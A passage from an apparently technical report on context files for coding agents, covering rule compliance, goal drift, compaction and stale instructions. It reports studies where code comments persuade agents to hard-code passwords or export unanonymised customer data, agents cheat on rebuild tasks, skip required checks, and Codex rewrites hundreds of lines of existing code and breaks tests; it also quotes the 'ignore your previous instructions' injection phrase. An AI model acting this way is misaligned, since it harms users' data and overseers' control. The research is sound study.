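Context files may still save time in particular cases. In opshin, one of Khatri's projects, the file included a warning that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full set 3.67 times per run without the file and 2.44 times with it, and finished about 23% sooner with the file. This result is only suggestive because it rests on five tasks. Evidence on resource use is also mixed, because Voria and colleagues cite a study in which projects with an AGENTS.md file had 28.6% shorter agent runs and used 16.6% fewer tokens (the units of text that models process).

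Following the rules can still have benefits that the tests in these studies don't measure, such as a changelog entry or a truthful disclosure. In SWE-CC, putting the rules in a local file raised compliance by almost nine points, while the share of tasks solved stayed about the same. A team that wants changelog entries has good reason to write the rule down and can judge it by whether the entries appear. It has much less reason to expect a general overview of the code to improve the agent's programming.

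### What a team can learn from checking a few rules

Checking a few rules at random is quite a good way to discover that agents ignore some of them. If agents never follow 37.3% of the rules in a long file, five rules chosen at random will include at least one of these about 90% of the time. Voria and colleagues conclude that checking a handful of rules reveals little about the others, which is true if the team wants to know which rules its agents ignore.

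A result with no failures is harder to interpret. If five randomly chosen rules all pass, the team can be 95% confident only that agents are breaking fewer than 45% of the rules in the file. The limit falls to 26% with ten rules and to just under 10% with thirty. These figures assume that each check is accurate and that one check per rule is enough to reveal a problem.

Teams seldom choose rules at random, however. They tend to pick ones that are easy to check, such as formatting rules, which agents usually follow without instructions. Ten clean results on style rules provide almost no evidence about whether the agent ran the required tests or disclosed its use of AI. A better sample includes rules of every kind, and somebody has to read the log of the run to check the rules about how the agent works.

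If agents follow most rules either always or never, a team with time for sixty checks will learn more by checking thirty rules on two changes each than by checking three rules on twenty changes each. Two passes are weak evidence about any single rule, since an agent that follows it 80% of the time will pass both checks 64% of the time. Where one violation would do serious harm, as with the online shop's rule about carts in a payment dispute, the team should check every relevant change.

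The results also apply only to the agent that produced them. In Yang and colleagues' study, GPT-5.3-Codex ran the required checks in 4% of its unaided runs and GPT-5.5 did so in 92%, with the same harness and rules. A team that switches models should test again.

The team can test whether a rule has any effect by removing it and rerunning a few of the same tasks. If the agent still stores every price as a BigDecimal without the rule that required it, its earlier compliance was not evidence that it follows the document.

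## Whether agents keep to the document over long runs

An agent that follows a rule in a ten-minute task may break it six hours into a long one. Goal drift occurs when an agent moves further from its given goal or limits as a run continues. If drift is common, a team can't check the first few changes in a run and assume the rest are just as good.

There are four main reasons to expect agents to depart from the document over a long run. As the conversation grows, the instructions at its start become a smaller part of what the model reads. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is told to run the tests after every edit and eventually stops, although the instruction is still in its context. The harness may also replace the conversation with a summary that omits a rule. Models tend to continue patterns, so an agent that has broken a rule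 several times may go on breaking it. Finally, the agent may come across text, such as a code comment, that gives reasons not to follow its instructions.

### The stock-trading experiment

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, introduced the usual way of measuring goal drift. Their agents managed investments for a fictional firm, with a goal such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies they invested in. The agents then received emails and news articles in favour of profit, but no instruction to change their goal. Each stock suited only one of the two goals, so the researchers could measure drift from what the agents bought. An agent that put 80% of its budget into stocks suited to its original goal without pressure, and 60% under pressure, had a drift score of 0.2.

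All four models tested (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) drifted to some degree. When the instructions named profit as the goal and the pressure favoured low emissions, scores after 30 rounds ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Telling the agent that profit was its "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly in every model.

In a harder test, the agents had to pursue profit first and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds of seeking profit, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned to its goal almost perfectly after 64 rounds, or more than 90,000 tokens. Agents drifted more by keeping stocks they should have sold than by buying the wrong ones.

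Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause of the drift by replacing the profit phase with filler text of the same length. Drift was mostly much lower, so distance from the instructions doesn't explain much of it. When they replaced the agent's earlier responses with random strings, drift grew with the number of such responses. They conclude that agents imitate their own earlier steps, but call this evidence only suggestive. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, also casts doubt on length as the cause. It describes a simulated vending-machine business in which agents' breakdowns weren't clearly linked to how full the context window was.

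### Comments that appeal to security or privacy

Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) tested drift in coding in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*. They gave GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 an AGENTS.md file with one limit, then 12 tasks in random order. In some runs, the code comments contained arguments against the limit. They ran each combination ten times.

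In one set of runs, the code belonged to a payment service. AGENTS.md required the agent to use saved login information for speed instead of rechecking the user's login token before sensitive operations, while the comments contained arguments for security. GPT-5 mini followed the rule at first but was breaking it every time by the ninth task. Haiku 4.5 and Grok mostly kept to it. Two other rules required the agent to write passwords into the source code or to export customer records without anonymising them. Comments against these rules made both GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 break them more often.

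When the roles were reversed, so that AGENTS.md required the safer option and the comments argued for the other, GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 hardly drifted. But after comments about the accuracy lost by removing personal details, Grok sometimes exported records that AGENTS.md required it to anonymise.

It's debatable how much of this is a fault. Some comments looked like official orders, including a notice that the legal department had banned the setting that AGENTS.md required. A careful developer would probably stop and ask which instruction applied. The rise over time is also hard to interpret, because agents had seen more hostile comments by the later tasks. Without such comments, Haiku 4.5 rarely broke its limits at any point in the 12 tasks. The codebases were small, and the rules were somewhat artificial. Still, the results suggest that anyone who can add a comment to the code can weaken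 a rule in the intent document, at least with some models.

### Drift inherited from an earlier agent

The other March 2026 study, *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026), repeated the stock-trading experiment with GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, testing the last two with and without extended reasoning. All five models kept to their goal through 30 rounds of pressure, apart from minor fluctuations, but the older GPT-4o mini drifted.

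The researchers then gave each model the record of a 30-round run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and had the model continue the run for ten rounds. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. With extended reasoning, Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but had trouble getting back to it. Only GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.1 recovered consistently, and only GPT-5.1 did so in the hardest version, where the goal also changed after 32 rounds.

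The size of the effect depends on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to rank patients by a fixed rule, nearly every model recovered from the same kind of handover. GPT-5 mini recovered well in the trading test but drifted badly in the coding experiment, so a model's resistance to one kind of pressure is a poor guide to its resistance to another. Teams often have one agent continue another's work or reopen an old session. These results are a reason not to pass on the full conversation from a run that went wrong.

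### What summaries leave out

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, measured which instructions survive compaction into a summary. In one benchmark, agents had to rebuild an existing program under three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth omitted 1.93, even though the summary prompt explicitly asked for lasting constraints.

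GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. Losses can build up because the model writes each summary from the previous one and has nowhere else to find a missing rule. But the two GPT models compacted most often, so they probably account for most of the later summaries, which may exaggerate the rise in omissions.

The researchers also examined 269 instructions from 44 real sessions in *SWE-chat*. The next summary kept 81% of them. It lost 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, 35.9% of those about how to work, and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that an agent can use its own files to recover what it is building, whereas an instruction like "don't touch the payment code" may exist only in the conversation.

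An agent that loses a rule doesn't necessarily break it. In the rebuilding tasks, the agents that cheated had begun before the first summary, so missing rules can't explain why they started. Salle and colleagues didn't measure whether losing rules in real sessions changed the final result.

Whether a rule survives compaction can depend on where it is stored. The three rules were in the user's first message, which the summary replaced. OpenCode, the harness in these tests, places AGENTS.md in the system prompt and keeps that prompt after compaction, so the same rules in AGENTS.md would have survived. Codex and Claude Code add context files as user messages, so a team using either should check whether the harness reloads the files after a summary.

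### Adherence within one session

McMillan's *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* tested an easier case, in which agents had no reason to break the rule. The context file told Claude Code to begin every new or changed function with the comment `// @tracked`. Without the instruction, agents added the comment to none of 1,669 functions, so any compliance came from the file.

McMillan tested whether compliance was affected by the file's length, the rule's position, a contradictory second file, or splitting the instructions across several files. None of these had a significant effect, and compliance with Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed at roughly 60% to 68% throughout. The evidence that length and contradiction don't matter is fairly strong within the range tested. For position and number of files, the experiment can rule out only effects larger than about six percentage points.

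During a session, the odds of compliance were on average 5.6% lower with each additional function the agent wrote. At that rate, compliance of 70% would fall to about 57% after ten more functions. However, McMillan had not planned to test for this pattern and noticed it while analysing the data. The decline also varied by task: it was steep when agents built an analytics page, mild when they reorganised a sidebar, and absent overall when they added a login system.

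Gradual forgetting doesn't explain this well. In sessions with at least one omission, the first typically came at the fourth function, and agents still followed the rule in 55.0% of the functions after it. Compliance also varied by file type. On the analytics task, compliance in component files fell from 98% among the first three functions to 14% among the sixteenth to twenty-third, but it stayed high in page and layout files.

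Claude Opus 4.6 showed a similar decline. Opus 4.7 complied more often, about 82% of the time, but it ran on a different version of Claude Code and sometimes asked a question instead of writing code, so the comparison is unreliable. Each session was a response to a single prompt, and McMillan makes no claim about longer sessions with summaries.

### Evidence from newer models

The models in these drift experiments are now old. The best evidence on newer models comes from *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026), in which agents built browser games from written specifications. A typical build took several hours and around a thousand model calls, with several compactions. A model then reviewed a sample of each agent's actions and judged that 99.7% of GPT-6.1 Sol's still served the task, as did 100% of GPT-6 Astra's and 96.1% of Kimi K3's. On the largest games, Kimi K3 did worst in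 the first quarter of the run, which is the opposite of what gradual drift would produce.

Most of Kimi K3's violations concerned how it had been told to work, such as starting to code when asked only to plan. Excluding these violations raises its figure to 99.3%. This fits the evidence from summaries that instructions about the process are more fragile than the goal.

An agent can work on the right game all day and still miss many of its requirements. The best agent scored only 64.7 out of 100 on tests of the specified behaviour. The agents faced no deliberate pressure to abandon their instructions, and nobody seems to have repeated the March 2026 experiments with these models.

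A team can test its own agent by adapting the method of *ContextEcho* (2026), which copied long Claude Code and Codex sessions at several points and questioned the model in each copy. The benchmark measures whether a model keeps its usual manner as an assistant, but a team could instead give each copy a small task that one of the team's rules covers.

### When the agent's copy is out of date

An agent can also go wrong by relying on information that has changed since it read it. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) gives the example of an agent maintaining an online shop. The agent reads a settings file that gives free shipping to orders of 100 or more. Somebody then lowers the threshold in the file to 50, without the agent seeing the change. When asked whether an order of 60 qualifies, the agent answers from the old copy in its context and wrongly says no.

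Liu and colleagues tested this with 40 questions whose answers were in local files. The agent first read a false version of a fact, and the benchmark then restored the true one. The table shows how many final answers were right.

| Help given to the agent | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 of 40 | 15 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| A notice that the file had changed | 26 of 40 | 23 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
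| A required look at the exact changes | 36 of 40 | 31 of 40 | 38 of 40 |
| Correcting or removing the old copy | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |

The last row shows results for the researchers' own tool, Concord, which links each passage in the context to the file it came from. When the file changes, Concord corrects the passage, or removes it and makes the agent read the file again. The perfect scores come from a small, artificial test, and the prototype detects only changes made through one editing tool.

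The same fault can affect an intent document. Suppose an agent loads the shop's context file at noon, when the rule is to delete abandoned carts after 30 days. At two o'clock, the shop changes the limit to 60 days. Unless the harness reloads the file, the agent will keep using 30. The agent is still following the document it received, so this isn't goal drift. Its work will pass a check against the noon version but fail one against the current version. The harness should therefore record which version the agent received, and the team has to decide whether unfinished work must meet the new one.

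Silently replacing the old text may not be enough to change an agent's goal. In another test, Menon and colleagues let agents pursue profit for 15 rounds, then changed the goal in the system prompt to low emissions without telling them. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched reliably, and Claude with extended reasoning usually did.

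Work done before the amendment also needs attention, because Concord doesn't revise plans or summaries based on an old copy of the document. In the trading tests, many agents that recognised a change of goal invested new money correctly but kept the stocks they held under the old goal. A coding agent could similarly use 60 days in new code but leave 30 in a test it wrote before the amendment. Someone should tell the agent what has changed, have it reread the document, and ask it to revise its plan and finished work.

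### Remedies during a run

**Restating the document.** OpenDev, the agent described in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, receives short reminders just before it would otherwise go wrong. In early experiments, reminders worked noticeably better as user messages than as system messages. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that drift levelled off even without goal reminders, and that reminders reduced it. However, it tested text rewriting and simulated conversations, not coding. McMillan recommends a hook that repeats the rule during the session, but did not test one.

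A reminder can restate a rule only if the rule has been saved. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) proposes extracting the user's constraints and storing them separately from the summary. Reminders also do little when an agent knows the rule but disregards it, as GPT-5.5 did when Yang and colleagues asked it to withdraw banned contributions.

**Starting a fresh session** removes the earlier steps that an agent might imitate, along with any outdated copies, but it leaves comments and bad examples in the code. The takeover experiments suggest that a fresh session should help, though none of these studies compared fresh sessions with long ones on the same coding work. A new session also loses every instruction that exists only in the conversation, so somebody should first move the ones that still apply into the document.

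In the detailed results for GLM 5.2, the agent was right in 17 of 18 cases when it reread a file after a notice, but in only 2 of 8 when it saw the notice and didn't reread. The gap is large, though the agent chose when to reread, so the cases may have differed in other ways. Rereading the rules before a commit takes little time, and it makes more sense to have the harness require it than to rely on the agent to do so.

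*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested a second model that watched an agent and intervened about once per task. An untrained supervisor raised the average score by 1.84 points out of 100, and a trained one raised it by 6.66. With a team of five agents, an untrained supervisor that intervened at every handover lowered the score by 7.14 points. The results show that adding a second model doesn't always help, but they can't show how well one would enforce an intent document, because the study used small models on search tasks and the agents drifted mostly by searching unproductively rather than by breaking rules.

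A hook is a more dependable way to enforce rules that a program can check, because it applies the same test throughout the run. If a rule needs judgement, a team can divide a long run into stages and have a person or a model judge review each stage before the agent builds on it.

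## How documents fall out of date and how to notice

Reloading a context file gives an agent the latest version, but that version may be wrong. In July 2026, the developers of pyflow, a program that analyses code without running it, moved some of their tests to another folder. The test command in their AGENTS.md still pointed to the old folder, even though they edited the file twice afterwards. Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) studied this line in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, along with two similar lines from other projects that had stayed wrong through 4 and 13 edits to their files. When they gave agents the pyflow line and a bug to fix, the agents nearly always fixed the bug but never corrected the line, so a maintainer who looked only at the result would not have noticed that the line was out of date.

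A missing folder is one of four faults that people tend to lump together as "out of date":

| Fault | Example | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Broken reference | A test command points to a folder that no longer exists | Searching the current code for the name |
| Rule the code never followed | A file bans a library that 100 places in the code already use | Running the rule against the code on the day somebody writes it |
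| Diverging copies | Two context files require different formatting tools | Comparing the files with each other |
| Changed wish | The legal department wants disputed carts kept for a year, and nobody writes this down | Asking people |

A rule that the code never followed isn't stale, because no later change made it wrong. It may still describe what the team wants.

As with the shop's cart requirement, a statement's wording may not show whether it is a rule or a description. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) gives the example "Use print() for progress messages". If the code now sends its messages through a logging library, the line is either a stale description or a rule that the code is breaking.

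### Broken references

*Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) reports the largest count of broken references. It covers 41,090 path claims (mentions of a file or folder in the repository) from the context files of 3,346 open-source projects. A program could not find 5.3% of these paths. Ghimire then reviewed a sample of 180 missing paths and judged only 76 to be real errors. The rest were mostly example paths, paths on the user's own machine or in the user's own project, and files that the build creates. Extrapolating from this sample gives an error rate of about 2.2% for all the claims, compared with 3.5% for READMEs, the introductory files that projects write for people.

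That is a low rate, but the test was easy to pass because it checked only whether a folder existed, not whether the folder still contained what the file described.

About 56% of the real errors had been wrong from the start. Some pointed to folders that a team had planned but never built, others to `skill.md` when the file was called `SKILL.md`, and a few seemed to be invented. The other 44% had become outdated. Ghimire and Damian also tracked 44,732 claims that were correct when written, and could follow the median claim for 1.7 months. About 2.6% of the claims (1,151) went stale because the path they named disappeared, and developers or agents corrected or removed 61% of the stale ones before the study ended.

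The 61% slightly overstates how often stale claims get repaired. In about three-fifths of those repairs, the same commit that moved the code also changed the claim, so no agent starting from a saved version could have read the wrong path. Without those repairs, about 720 claims outlasted the change that broke them, and 445 (about 62%) were still in place at the end, when they had been stale for a median of 59 days. A reference that isn't fixed along with the code will probably stay broken for a while.

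Half of the stale claims with a clear history named a path that disappeared within 20 days of the claim being written. Ghimire and Damian suggest that teams may write these files while they are still reorganising the code. But the study followed the typical project for only 67 days, so it was unlikely to catch claims that went stale later. About 1% of claims went stale each month. At that rate, roughly 11% would go stale within a year, not counting repairs.

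Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, report a figure that sounds much worse. They flagged at least one stale reference in 23.0% of 356 repositories. Their method looks for names of functions, constants, libraries, scripts and files that were in the code when the context file first appeared but have since disappeared. For example, the instructions in Microsoft's pr-metrics project still mentioned a library called tsyringe, which was no longer in the code.

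The two results are compatible because one counts claims and the other counts repositories. Ghimire and Damian's projects average about 12 path claims each. If every claim independently has a 2.2% chance of being wrong, the chance that a project has at least one wrong claim is 1 − 0.978^12, or roughly 24%. Treude and Baltes also found a low rate per reference, flagging 230 of 18,048 (1.27%).

However, the 24% and 23% figures are close partly by luck. Errors cluster in certain projects. If they were spread evenly, about half of the projects in each study would have had at least one missing or stale item, but the actual shares were 28% and 23%. The true share of projects with a wrong path is therefore probably below 24%. The studies also count different things. Treude and Baltes include code names as well as paths but leave out anything that never existed. In Ghimire and Damian's data, the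 closest equivalent is the share of projects with a stale path that nobody had fixed, which was 6.8%.

Not all of Treude and Baltes's flags were correct. One of the researchers inspected 50 and found that 32 were genuine, 6 were unclear and 12 were false, often because the program had mistaken an ordinary English word for code. The method also misses every reference added after the file's first version. Treude and Baltes treat the 23.0% as a sign that the method works rather than as a measurement of how common the problem is.

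### Rules the code never followed

Ghimire and Damian also checked 184 dependency rules, which restrict what one part of a program may import from other parts or from outside libraries. A typical rule forbids a program's core from importing its user interface. Their program flagged 51 rules as already broken on the day they were written, and a review confirmed 33 of them, or 18% of the 184. For 26 of the 33, all the code that broke the rule was older than the project's first context file.

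Nobody had broken these rules after reading them, because the teams had added them to code that already did the opposite, often while moving away from an old library. One project's file bans a user interface library called MUI and includes a note that the team is removing it. The code imported MUI in 132 places when the rule appeared and in 74 by the end of the study. Another file bans a Go library, `encoding/json`, from business code that imported it in 107 places both times, with no hint that the ban is a goal rather than current practice.

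The true figure may be higher than 18%, because the program also missed violations in 5 of 40 rules that it had passed. If it missed violations at the same rate in the other rules it passed, about a quarter of the rules were broken. But about half of the dependency rules that Ghimire and Damian found were too vague for a program to check, and the rules it did check all concern imports, so the figure is weak evidence about rules on testing or security.

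Ghimire and Damian recommend marking such a rule as a goal and stating the current exceptions. This matters even more if the team turns the rule into an executable check. A check for the `encoding/json` rule would report 107 violations on its first run, none of them caused by the change under review, and somebody would soon switch it off. A better check would store the 107 known cases and fail only on new ones.

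Such a check would rarely fire. Of 7,480 later commits that touched code covered by one of the rules, only 14 added a confirmed violation. The rate was 0.29% (5 violations) for commits with visible signs of a coding agent and 0.16% (9 violations) for the others. With so few violations, the difference could easily be chance.

### Copies that diverge

Many teams use several agents, so they keep several context files. Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, examined 3,387 files from 1,000 repositories. Among the more popular repositories that had any such file, 42.2% had files in more than one format.

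Dawarich, an application that records where its users have been, has two instruction files that conflict. AGENTS.md specifies Prettier as the tool for checking JavaScript formatting, while CLAUDE.md requires Biome. Codex reads AGENTS.md, and Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md by default. Two developers using different agents could therefore have the same file formatted to different standards, even if both agents follow their instructions correctly.

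Shanto and colleagues checked how common this is in 386 pairs of sections that covered the same topic in two formats within one repository. Two people judged whether an agent would act differently depending on which section it followed, and found that it would in 62 pairs (16.1%). The researchers found no contradictory pairs, but they reserved that word for instructions that an agent could not follow at the same time, and any difference that changes what the agent does is already a problem for the shop.

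Some of the 62 differences are probably deliberate. Half of all the pairs applied to different folders or components, and a website and its server may well need different test commands. Shanto and colleagues don't report how many of the 62 applied to the same part of the code.

Divergence is also hard to spot by looking at the files. Where AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md both existed, they covered nearly the same topics (median overlap 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1), but the overlap between their headings was only 0.27. A developer who updates "Running tests" in one file may not realise that "Test commands" in the other needs the same edit.

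The simplest remedy is to have fewer copies. *Software Engineering at Google* recommends, in its documentation chapter, choosing one document as the primary source, merging the others into it, and retiring the duplicates. For context files, this would mean keeping the shared requirements in one file and using the others only for what is specific to one agent. Merging takes some care, because about half of the pairs that Shanto and colleagues compared contained different but compatible information, and deleting either one would lose part of it.

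### How teams maintain these files

Estimates of how often teams revise their context files vary widely. Xu and Wu cite a study of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of the AI configuration files had never changed after being added. Ghimire and Damian report that 38% had never changed in the open-source projects they studied, and they cite a census of popular projects in which developers had edited four in five sets of instructions. The age of the files and the popularity of the projects presumably explain part of the variation.

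An unrevised file isn't necessarily wrong, since the things it describes may not have changed. Nor does an active file have to be right, as pyflow's test command shows. A better sign is what prompts the edits. Shanto and colleagues looked at 448 files in the records of pull requests that coding agents had submitted, and the pattern differed by format:

| Format | Most common circumstance of an edit | Share of edits |
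|---|---|---|
| CLAUDE.md | In the same pull request as a code change | 65.2% |
| AGENTS.md | Alone, with no obvious cause | 52.5% |
| Copilot instructions | Within two weeks after an agent's pull request failed or needed heavy review | 48.2% |

In Ghimire and Damian's data, developers fixed 73% of the stale paths in AGENTS.md files but only 59% of those in CLAUDE.md files, even though CLAUDE.md files are the ones that change along with the code. The Copilot files had the lowest rate, 43%, which makes sense if people mostly open them after something has gone wrong. The two studies used different projects, so the mismatch may not mean much, but it is a reason not to treat frequent edits as proof that a file is kept accurate.

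When these files change, they mostly grow. Across all topics, the edits that Shanto and colleagues analysed added 4,297 headings and removed 1,099, or about four additions for every removal. Adding a line after a mistake is easy. Removing one is harder, because somebody has to be confident that nobody needs it, and most lines don't record why they were added.

### What a program can detect

The easiest check is to search for names that no longer exist in the code. Treude and Baltes's version uses only Git's built-in search command and can run automatically on every change. It extracts anything in the context file that looks like code, then checks whether each name existed in the code when the file first appeared and whether it exists now. About a third of its flags may be wrong, but this hardly matters because the affected repositories had a median of one flag each. A team could extend the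 method to later edits by comparing each line with the code on the day somebody added that line.

This search can't find paths that never existed, which make up more than half of the real path errors. A program that reports every missing path would find them, but it would also raise many false alarms. In Ghimire and Damian's sample, 30 of 32 paths that had once existed were real errors, compared with 31% of those that never had. The best time to run this broader check is when somebody writes the line, because the author knows then whether `src/example/` is a mistake or an illustration.

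Other descriptions are out of date even though every name in them still exists. For 13 days after Supabase, a database company, moved its dashboard to version 19 of the React library, an instruction file still described the dashboard as using React 18 and instructed agents to skip the newer patterns. A search for "React" would not have revealed the error, because the name still appeared throughout the code. Treude and Baltes suggest adapting existing tools that compare installation instructions with a project's list of libraries, but nobody has yet tested these tools on context files.

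A broader approach is to watch the code that a document covers. *Codified Context* (Vasilopoulos, 2026) describes a detector that does this for a 108,000-line multiplayer game with 34 specification documents, most covering one subsystem each. The detector uses a list of the source files in each subsystem. At the start of each session, a script reads the recent commits. If a subsystem's source files have changed but its specification hasn't, the script adds a warning to the agent's context.

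Vasilopoulos had good reason to want such a warning, since at least twice an outdated document led an agent to write code that conflicted with recent changes. In one case, the game's combat specification still described an old way of storing characters' statistics, so the agent calculated damage from fields that were being phased out. The code looked correct, and only testing revealed the fault.

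The detector doesn't analyze the meaning of either text, so it would presumably warn about a bug fix that leaves the specification accurate, and correcting a typo in the specification could stop the warning. Like every check based on trace links, it also depends on a complete list of files. Vasilopoulos doesn't report how many of its warnings were correct, and the evidence comes from one developer on one project. Still, it can flag a description that contains no broken names, which a search can't do.

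### Why no program detects a changed wish

Suppose the online shop's managers decide in a meeting that customers should be able to recover their carts for 60 days, but nobody writes the decision down. The intent document, the code and the tests still agree on 30 days, and every link between them is intact.

The repository would be identical, file for file, if the managers had decided to keep the 30 days. Any program that reads only the repository must therefore give the same answer in both cases, so it will either miss the change in what the managers want or raise a false alarm when nothing has changed. A more capable model doesn't help, because the repository doesn't contain the information. A tool with access to the minutes of the meeting or to customers' complaints might detect something, but only because somebody had recorded the new wish, or a hint of it, outside the repository.

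Companies had this problem long before coding agents. Wnuk, Gorschek and Zahda (2012), in *Obsolete software requirements*, surveyed 219 practitioners about requirements that no longer have any value for customers or users. Most found such requirements by hand. Fewer than 10% of the answers mentioned automation, and some of that was only searching or filtering for items a person had already marked obsolete. Among respondents who considered the problem at least somewhat serious, 76.8% had no process, method or tool for dealing with it.

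The survey is old, and it collected opinions from people the researchers could reach, not measurements. It also covers only requirements that nobody needs any more, not those still needed in a different form. But its respondents' views on which requirements expire soonest are useful for deciding what to review. They rated requirements that were misunderstood, inconsistent or ambiguous from the start as the most likely to become obsolete. They considered requirements from customers and users more likely to become obsolete than those from domain experts, and requirements based on laws and standards the least likely of all.

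### A maintenance procedure

Since no single check covers all four faults, it helps to store a little extra information with each important statement: who answers for it, why it exists, when to review it, and when to delete it. For the shop, three entries might look like this:

| Statement | Owner | Reason | Review when | Delete when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete abandoned carts at 30 days | Privacy lead | The shop doesn't want to keep customers' data longer than they need it | The clean-up code changes, the holiday season ends, or six months pass | The shop stops storing carts |
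| Run the cart tests with `pytest tests/carts` | Developer in charge of the tests | The full set of tests takes 20 minutes | The folder moves or the command finds no tests | The full set is fast enough to run every time |
| Don't use the old payment library in new code | Payments team | The team is replacing it, and 40 files still use it | A new file imports it, or the number of files stops falling | No file uses it |

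**The owner** receives the warnings and decides whether the statement still holds, even if someone else writes the update. According to Google's chapter, documents without owners go stale and become hard to maintain. Averaged across formats, only 18.8% of files in Shanto and colleagues' sample had a section on ownership, and 26.6% had one on when to update the file.

The owner can tell from **the reason** which outside events matter. Since the 30 days exist to protect privacy, a new law on data retention calls for a review, but a cheaper storage contract doesn't.

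Both events and dates should trigger a review. Shanto and colleagues propose three occasions: an agent's error, a change to the repository, and a regular check of accuracy. A program can watch the repository and warn the privacy lead when a pull request changes code that has a trace link to the cart requirement. The privacy lead then either edits the requirement or confirms that it still holds. The confirmation should count as a review, so that nobody has to make a pointless edit to clear the warning. Noticing that people's wishes have changed depends on the regular check, in which the owner has to ask them what they want now. Asking "If we were choosing the period today, would we choose 30 days?" makes people think about the decision again, while "Is this still correct?" invites a quick yes.

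The deletion condition counters these files' tendency to grow. It also keeps people from deleting too much, since a stale line may need correcting instead. In Mehtiyev and colleagues' experiment, correcting the outdated instructions stopped agents from using the old paths. Deleting them stopped most of this use, but some agents still guessed the old folder. Removing the outdated test command also didn't save Claude Sonnet 5.5 any steps, because the model then had to find the right one.

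Nobody has tested this procedure as a whole, and it takes time. When a session affected a document, Vasilopoulos spent about five minutes updating it. Reviewing all the documents took another 30 to 45 minutes every two weeks, bringing the total to one to two hours a week. That was for roughly 26,000 lines of documents, far more than most projects have, but a team would also need time to agree on the changes. A long context file doesn't need a separate entry for every line. A single owner and review date can cover the style rules and folder descriptions, while statements about money, customers' data or legal duties should have their own.

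## What to do when the document and the code disagree

Even a team that reviews its documents regularly will have some statements that don't match the code. An agent that finds one has to follow either the document or the code. If nobody has written a precedence rule (a statement of which source governs when two disagree), the agent uses its default, which is nearly always to follow the document.

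### What agents do by default

Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the code consistently used one convention and the context file prescribed another. Some conflicts were about style, such as whether to report progress with print statements or a logging library. Others affected the program's behaviour, such as how it stored amounts of money. Each project came with a request for a new feature that required four or five choices between conventions but didn't mention them. For every kind of conflict, some projects swapped the conventions between the code and the context file, so a model's bias towards one convention couldn't favour either source. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol attempted each project twice as it stood and twice with an extra sentence about precedence, making 320 runs.

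Without the extra sentence, 90.1% of the agents' choices matched the file and only 4.2% matched the code. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in its final reply in 79 of 80 runs, but still usually followed the file. One of its replies listed the existing modules that "go against CLAUDE.md", as if the code were at fault.

Codex mentioned the conflict in 2 of 80 runs. In 20 runs it rewrote existing code to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines. The project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20 runs. In one project, Codex replaced the `Column` component with plain text values, so tests that imported `Column` no longer worked.

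Only those 17 runs failed the tests. Claude Code passed every time, even though 86.4% of its choices matched the outdated file, so a team that relied on its tests wouldn't have noticed.

*The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) had already reported an even stronger preference for the document. The researchers wrote an engineering standard with ten rules and had the existing code contradict either four or all ten of them. In 39 trials, agents followed the standard in every contested decision. In some trials the standard prescribed good practice, such as storing money in whole cents, and the code did the opposite. In others the researchers swapped the two, and the agents wrote the worse code, so they can't have been just writing sensible code that matched the standard by coincidence.

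In a second experiment, they compared a correct standard, no standard and a bad one, with ten trials of each:

| What the agent had | Decisions made the better way |
|---|---|
| A standard that agreed with good existing code | 100% |
| Good existing code and no standard | 33% |
| Good existing code and a standard that prescribed worse practice | 0% |

Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that deleting an out-of-date convention file is better than leaving it in place. This makes sense if all of its rules are wrong, as they were in their study. But most real files contain both correct and incorrect rules, and a team that deletes a whole file because of one stale line loses the benefit of the correct ones. The table also shows how much a correct rule helps. Agents with good code to copy but no standard chose the better form only a third of the time.

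### Why agents favour the document

Xu and Wu attribute the behaviour to the way the two sources reach the model. The harness puts the context file in the prompt as an instruction, and Claude Code adds that "These instructions OVERRIDE any default behavior". The model sees the code only as tool output, when the agent opens a file. Developers train models to rank instructions above tool output so that a web page containing "ignore your previous instructions" can't take control of the agent. This ranking also gives a stale description of the code more authority than the code itself.

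This is plausible, and the effect doesn't require Claude Code's emphatic wording, since Codex adds nothing like it and followed the file even more often. The main evidence is that the extra sentence, also an instruction, reversed the outcome. But a clear instruction about this exact conflict would probably do that whatever caused the default behavior.

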